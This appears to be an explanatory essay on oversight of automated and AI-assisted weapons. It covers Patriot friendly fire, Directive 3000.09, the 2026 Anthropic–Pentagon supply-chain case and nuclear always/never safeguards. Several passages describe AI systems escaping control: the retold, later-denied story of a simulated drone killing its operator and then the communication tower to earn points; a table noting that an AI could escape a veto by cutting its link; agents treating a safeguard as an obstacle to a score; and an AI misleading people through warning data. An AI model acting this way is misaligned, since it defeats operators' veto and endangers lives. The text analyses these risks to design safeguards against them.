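Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can launch interceptors automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it shot down two allied aircraft. The version used then followed rules that programmers had written, so it was not AI in today's sense, but it divided the work between computer and crew much as an AI controller would.

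On 22 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The battery's crew fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had reported a ballistic missile. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

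The Tornado's crew had no way to correct the error, because the aircraft's identification equipment had failed. Patriot sends aircraft a coded radio challenge, known as "identification friend or foe" (IFF), which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The US investigation found that the Patriot crew had acted within the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense" (DVIDS, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British findings were that the troops were inexperienced, relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them identify the aircraft (The Register, 2004). They had about a minute to decide, according to the British accident summary.

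Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a form of authentication, but authentication can fail differently in a weapon than in other systems. A chlorine pump ignores a command without a valid code, usually without harm. An aircraft that gives no valid reply may be an enemy or a friend with a broken transponder, and ignoring it may be as dangerous as shooting at it.

The crews also saw little of the evidence behind a classification. MIT Technology Review describes a control station that displayed the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen. In a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened the operators' ability to keep track of other aircraft.

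A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board (2005), concluded that Patriot's "largely automatic" operation suited heavy missile attacks but not the 2003 Iraq war, in which Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while allied aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If the system mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, making 31% of its missile reports wrong. In a war with 900 real missiles and the same number of flights, fewer than one report in 200 would be wrong. Training crews to trust the software could therefore be sensible in a war with many missiles but deadly in one with few, even if the error rate per flight stayed the same.

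The panel recommended repairing the IFF system, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft, improving the links between air-defence systems and giving operators more control. More control helps only if the operators also have more information. Even with 31% of reports wrong, the chance that a reported missile is real is 69%, far above the 9% above which firing leads to fewer deaths in the earlier example. A careful crew that knew only this would still fire. Data from another radar, or a few more seconds of the object's flight path, could change the decision.

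Safe corridors don't depend on recognising the aircraft, just as banning robotaxis from freeways doesn't depend on their recognising construction zones. But an enemy who learns where a corridor lies can fly along it. Commanders accepted a similar risk after the second shootdown. According to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, they barred crews from using the fully automatic mode and told pilots to use an unencrypted IFF signal, which was more reliable. An unencrypted signal reduces misjudgment but is easier for an enemy to imitate. Using it was probably a good choice against Iraq, whose air force hardly flew, but would be a poor one against an enemy with many aircraft.

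### Deception, jamming and capture

Armies deceive weapons in many of the ways that outsiders deceive cars, but they can spend much more on it and watch how the weapons respond. Decoys are the oldest method. If a drone cannot tell real tanks from inflatable ones, and there are four inflatable tanks for every real one, four attacks in five will be wasted. A worse deception would lead the drone to attack its own side or civilians.

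Jamming drowns out the radio link between a weapon and its operator. The designer therefore has to decide in advance what the weapon will do when it loses contact, and each choice reduces some threats but increases others.

| When it loses contact, the drone | Misjudgment | Manipulation | Active attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks the target its pilot chose | Nobody can correct an error | Jamming achieves little | An AI could escape a veto by cutting the link |
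| Breaks off and flies home | An error does no harm | Jamming stops the attack | An AI gains no freedom to attack by cutting the link |
| Lands where it is | An error usually does no harm | Jamming stops the attack, and the enemy may capture the drone | An AI gains no freedom to attack by cutting the link |

The Ukrainian drones with Skynode computers take the first option. This is reasonable because the pilot chose the target only moments earlier. The same choice would be much harder to justify for a drone that searched for targets on its own for hours, because the situation on the ground could change after the last human decision.

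An enemy who captures a weapon gets its hardware and possibly a copy of its model, which they can use to test disguises quickly. Captured cryptographic keys may also let them send false commands. Designers can limit the damage by giving each drone its own key that expires after the mission. The model is harder to protect, because every drone of the same type usually carries the same one. Erasing the memory when someone opens the case helps, but a skilled enemy may get around that.

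### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09. Its current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, so the Ukrainian drones would count as semi-autonomous.

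The Department of Defense's directive distinguishes "unintended engagements" from interference by unauthorised parties. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable harm to bystanders. On interference, the 2012 version referred to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", while the 2023 version refers to unauthorised parties "interfering with the operation of the system". The new wording is broader, because a jammer can interfere with a drone without taking control of it.

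These categories describe outcomes, so they do not match misjudgment and manipulation exactly. An enemy decoy can cause an unintended engagement without anyone breaking into the weapon. The directive's definition of "failure" also lists human error and software mistakes alongside jamming, spoofing, decoys and cyberattacks. Grouping them makes sense for testing, since a weapon has to work despite all of them, but it is less helpful after an accident, when investigators need to know whether to correct the software or look for an intruder.

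An AI working against its safeguards is not an "unauthorized party", and the directive does not require anyone to treat it as an adversary. Some of its provisions would still help. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour, and people must be able to deactivate a weapon that behaves in unintended ways. The directive also requires an autonomous weapon to keep its attacks within the time and area its commanders intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or request an operator's input, but if its communications are jammed, it can only break off.

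The policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot. It also states that minimising failures does not mean never engaging targets. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before they enter service, although the deputy secretary can waive this requirement in cases of urgent military need.

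Weapons that defend a staffed base against sudden or massed attacks are exempt if an operator supervises them and their targets are equipment, not people. A system like Patriot would probably qualify. The exemption is understandable, because nobody has time to approve each shot during a missile barrage. But limiting targets to equipment doesn't always protect people, since in 2003 Patriot mistook aircraft with people inside for missiles. Exempt weapons still have to pass testing and legal review, and those tests should include many friendly aircraft and few real missiles.

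Scharre (2023), a specialist in autonomous weapons, notes that the 2023 text added a requirement for technology that the relevant personnel can understand and audit, and links it to the rise of deep learning. That text still appears to be in force. In July 2026, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) was still calling for an update, arguing that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The Pentagon is also reorganising around these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on plans for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

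### When the supplier can alter the model

The directive also lists enemy infiltration of the supply chain as a cause of failure. In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic went to court over a harder problem, the possibility that the supplier itself was the source of manipulation.

The US military had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused on 26 February 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts.

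The Pentagon argued that it could not depend on a supplier that might disable or change its product over a disagreement. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes a Pentagon memorandum that cited Anthropic's ability to alter Claude's restrictions and weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour. The memorandum also mentioned an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. It also argued that it had no control over its models once they were running in classified systems, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

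On 27 August, the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) ruled for Anthropic on one designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. By then, nobody disputed that Anthropic lacked backdoor access to deployed models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The limits on military use existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them.

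The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, which was made under a broader law, by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It accepted that Anthropic had no kill switch, but reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military cannot keep using old versions forever. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read "manipulate" as requiring subversive and deceptive acts, which would exclude a supplier that openly enforces restrictions on its product.

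On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case. The September ruling stands in the meantime.

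The courts disagreed less about the technology than their rulings suggest. A supplier without remote access cannot change the copy a customer is already running, but it can change the next copy it delivers. Customers can protect themselves by running their own tests before installing updates, keeping the previous version available and having a second supplier. Tests may still miss a behaviour that appears only in rare conditions, so a weapon also needs safeguards that no model supplier controls.

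Unlike a secret change to the model, an open contractual restriction is not manipulation in the engineering sense, because it deceives nobody and compromises no system. Every company that trains models could secretly change them, so excluding Anthropic removes only one possible source of manipulation. The Pentagon can fairly reply that a supplier that objects to certain uses has a clearer reason to interfere with them. However, the California judge found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

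The same restriction can also guard against misjudgment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. That judgment concerned the models of early 2026 and has to be tested again for each new version. The Pentagon could run those tests itself, which would make it less dependent on the supplier's opinion, whether favourable or unfavourable.

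### The drone that turned on its operator

The best-known story of a weapon attacking its own side's safeguards describes a test that never took place. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the drone killed its human operator because the operator sometimes refused permission to attack, which kept it from earning points. After its trainers taught it not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

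The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then said that he had misspoken and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military, although he still considered the outcome plausible.

The story does illustrate a real mistake in scoring. Suppose the drone earns 10 points for each site it destroys, and the operator vetoes 30 of 100 attacks. The drone earns 700 points if it obeys and 1,000 if it kills the operator at the start. A penalty of more than 300 points for killing the operator makes that score lower than obeying, but destroying the tower still earns 300 points more than obeying.

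A better rule awards points only for attacks that the operator approved, so the drone gains nothing by silencing the operator. It could still earn more by persuading the operator to approve more attacks, for example by reporting a doubtful target as certain. The operator therefore needs a view of the target that does not come from the AI. Engineers can also build the trigger to work only after it receives a signed approval. This protects the operator's veto whatever the AI has learned, but it lets an enemy stop the drone from firing by jamming the link.

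No disclosed case involves an AI weapon attacking its operator or safeguards. The closest evidence is the behaviour of OpenAI's agents in July 2026, which treated a safeguard as an obstacle to getting a score. But those agents were general-purpose models, and software that only steers a drone towards a chosen tank is no more likely to plan an attack on its operator than K-water's prediction models are to plan one on a limiter. The risk would be much more realistic if a general-purpose model chose the targets.

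### Nuclear weapons and the always/never requirement

Nuclear weapons must meet what engineers call the "always/never" requirement. They must always work when a legitimate authority orders their use, and they must never detonate otherwise. US designers treat accident, theft and unauthorised use as separate ways the "never" half can fail, with different protections for each.

Since 1968, the US standard has required the chance of accidental nuclear detonation to be below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident such as a fire or crash. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating the first figure with 95% confidence would take three billion weapon lifetimes without a detonation. Designers therefore rely on simple physical principles. A "strong link" blocks the firing signal unless it receives a pattern that an accident is extremely unlikely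 to produce. A "weak link" is a part essential to detonation that fails at a lower temperature than the strong link, so a fire disables the bomb before the strong link fails.

Guards and vaults protect weapons against theft, as do devices that disable a weapon when someone tampers with it. Many weapons also have a permissive action link, a coded lock that guards against unauthorised use and shuts down after a few wrong attempts. If the lock allows ten attempts at a six-digit code, guessing has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. An AI's speed does not help, because the lock limits the number of guesses. A two-person rule also forbids anyone from handling a weapon or carrying out a launch order alone.

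Each extra lock makes it slightly harder to ensure that a weapon always works when validly ordered. If ten locks must all open before the weapon can be used, and each works 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, about one valid order in 100 will fail.

Some of these measures would still work if an AI held part of the command chain, but others would depend on its role.

| Measure | Protects against | With an AI in the command chain |
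|---|---|---|
| Strong and weak links | Accident | Still prevent accidental detonation, but do not stop a launch that follows the full procedure |
| Guards and vaults | Theft | Still work, unless the AI controls the doors and alarms |
| Coded locks | Unauthorised use | Still work if the AI never holds the code, but may fail if it stores or relays the code |
| Two-person rule | Unauthorised use by one person | Works if both people can check the order without the AI, but may fail if they rely on the same AI display |
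| Several communication channels | A valid order that does not arrive | Still help, unless the same AI manages all of them |

None of these measures checks whether the reason for an order is true. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles after its satellites misread sunlight reflected from clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. If Soviet leaders had believed the report and ordered a launch, the order would have been genuine and every lock would have opened. An AI that interprets warning data could therefore contribute to a nuclear war without access to any code, by making a mistake, being deceived by an enemy or deliberately misleading people.

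*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) argues that military AI should meet risk limits as strict as those developed in nuclear engineering, and that AI companies are replacing such limits with looser ideas of safety. Part of its case rests on the poor performance of AI systems, which has improved a great deal since, but the argument about limits does not depend on this. An AI that is right 99.99% of the time would be excellent at most jobs, but its error rate would still be 100 times the one-in-a-million limit on the chance of a nuclear bomb detonating in a fire. The two rates measure different events, so a military would first have to set a limit for false warnings and then show that the whole warning system met it.

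Governments have publicly committed to human control over different stages of nuclear weapons use. In its 2022 nuclear policy, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In December 2024, the US Congress stated that AI should not weaken the requirement for deliberate human action in carrying out a president's decision.

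The American wording of 2022 is the strongest of these because it also covers the information that reaches the president. The agreement with China covers only the decision, so a leader could still act on a warning that no person had checked. Russia had made no comparable public commitment by the time of that agreement. None of these commitments provides for inspections, which would be difficult anyway because inspectors cannot tell from outside a command centre whether an officer examines the raw sensor data or simply accepts the AI's conclusion.
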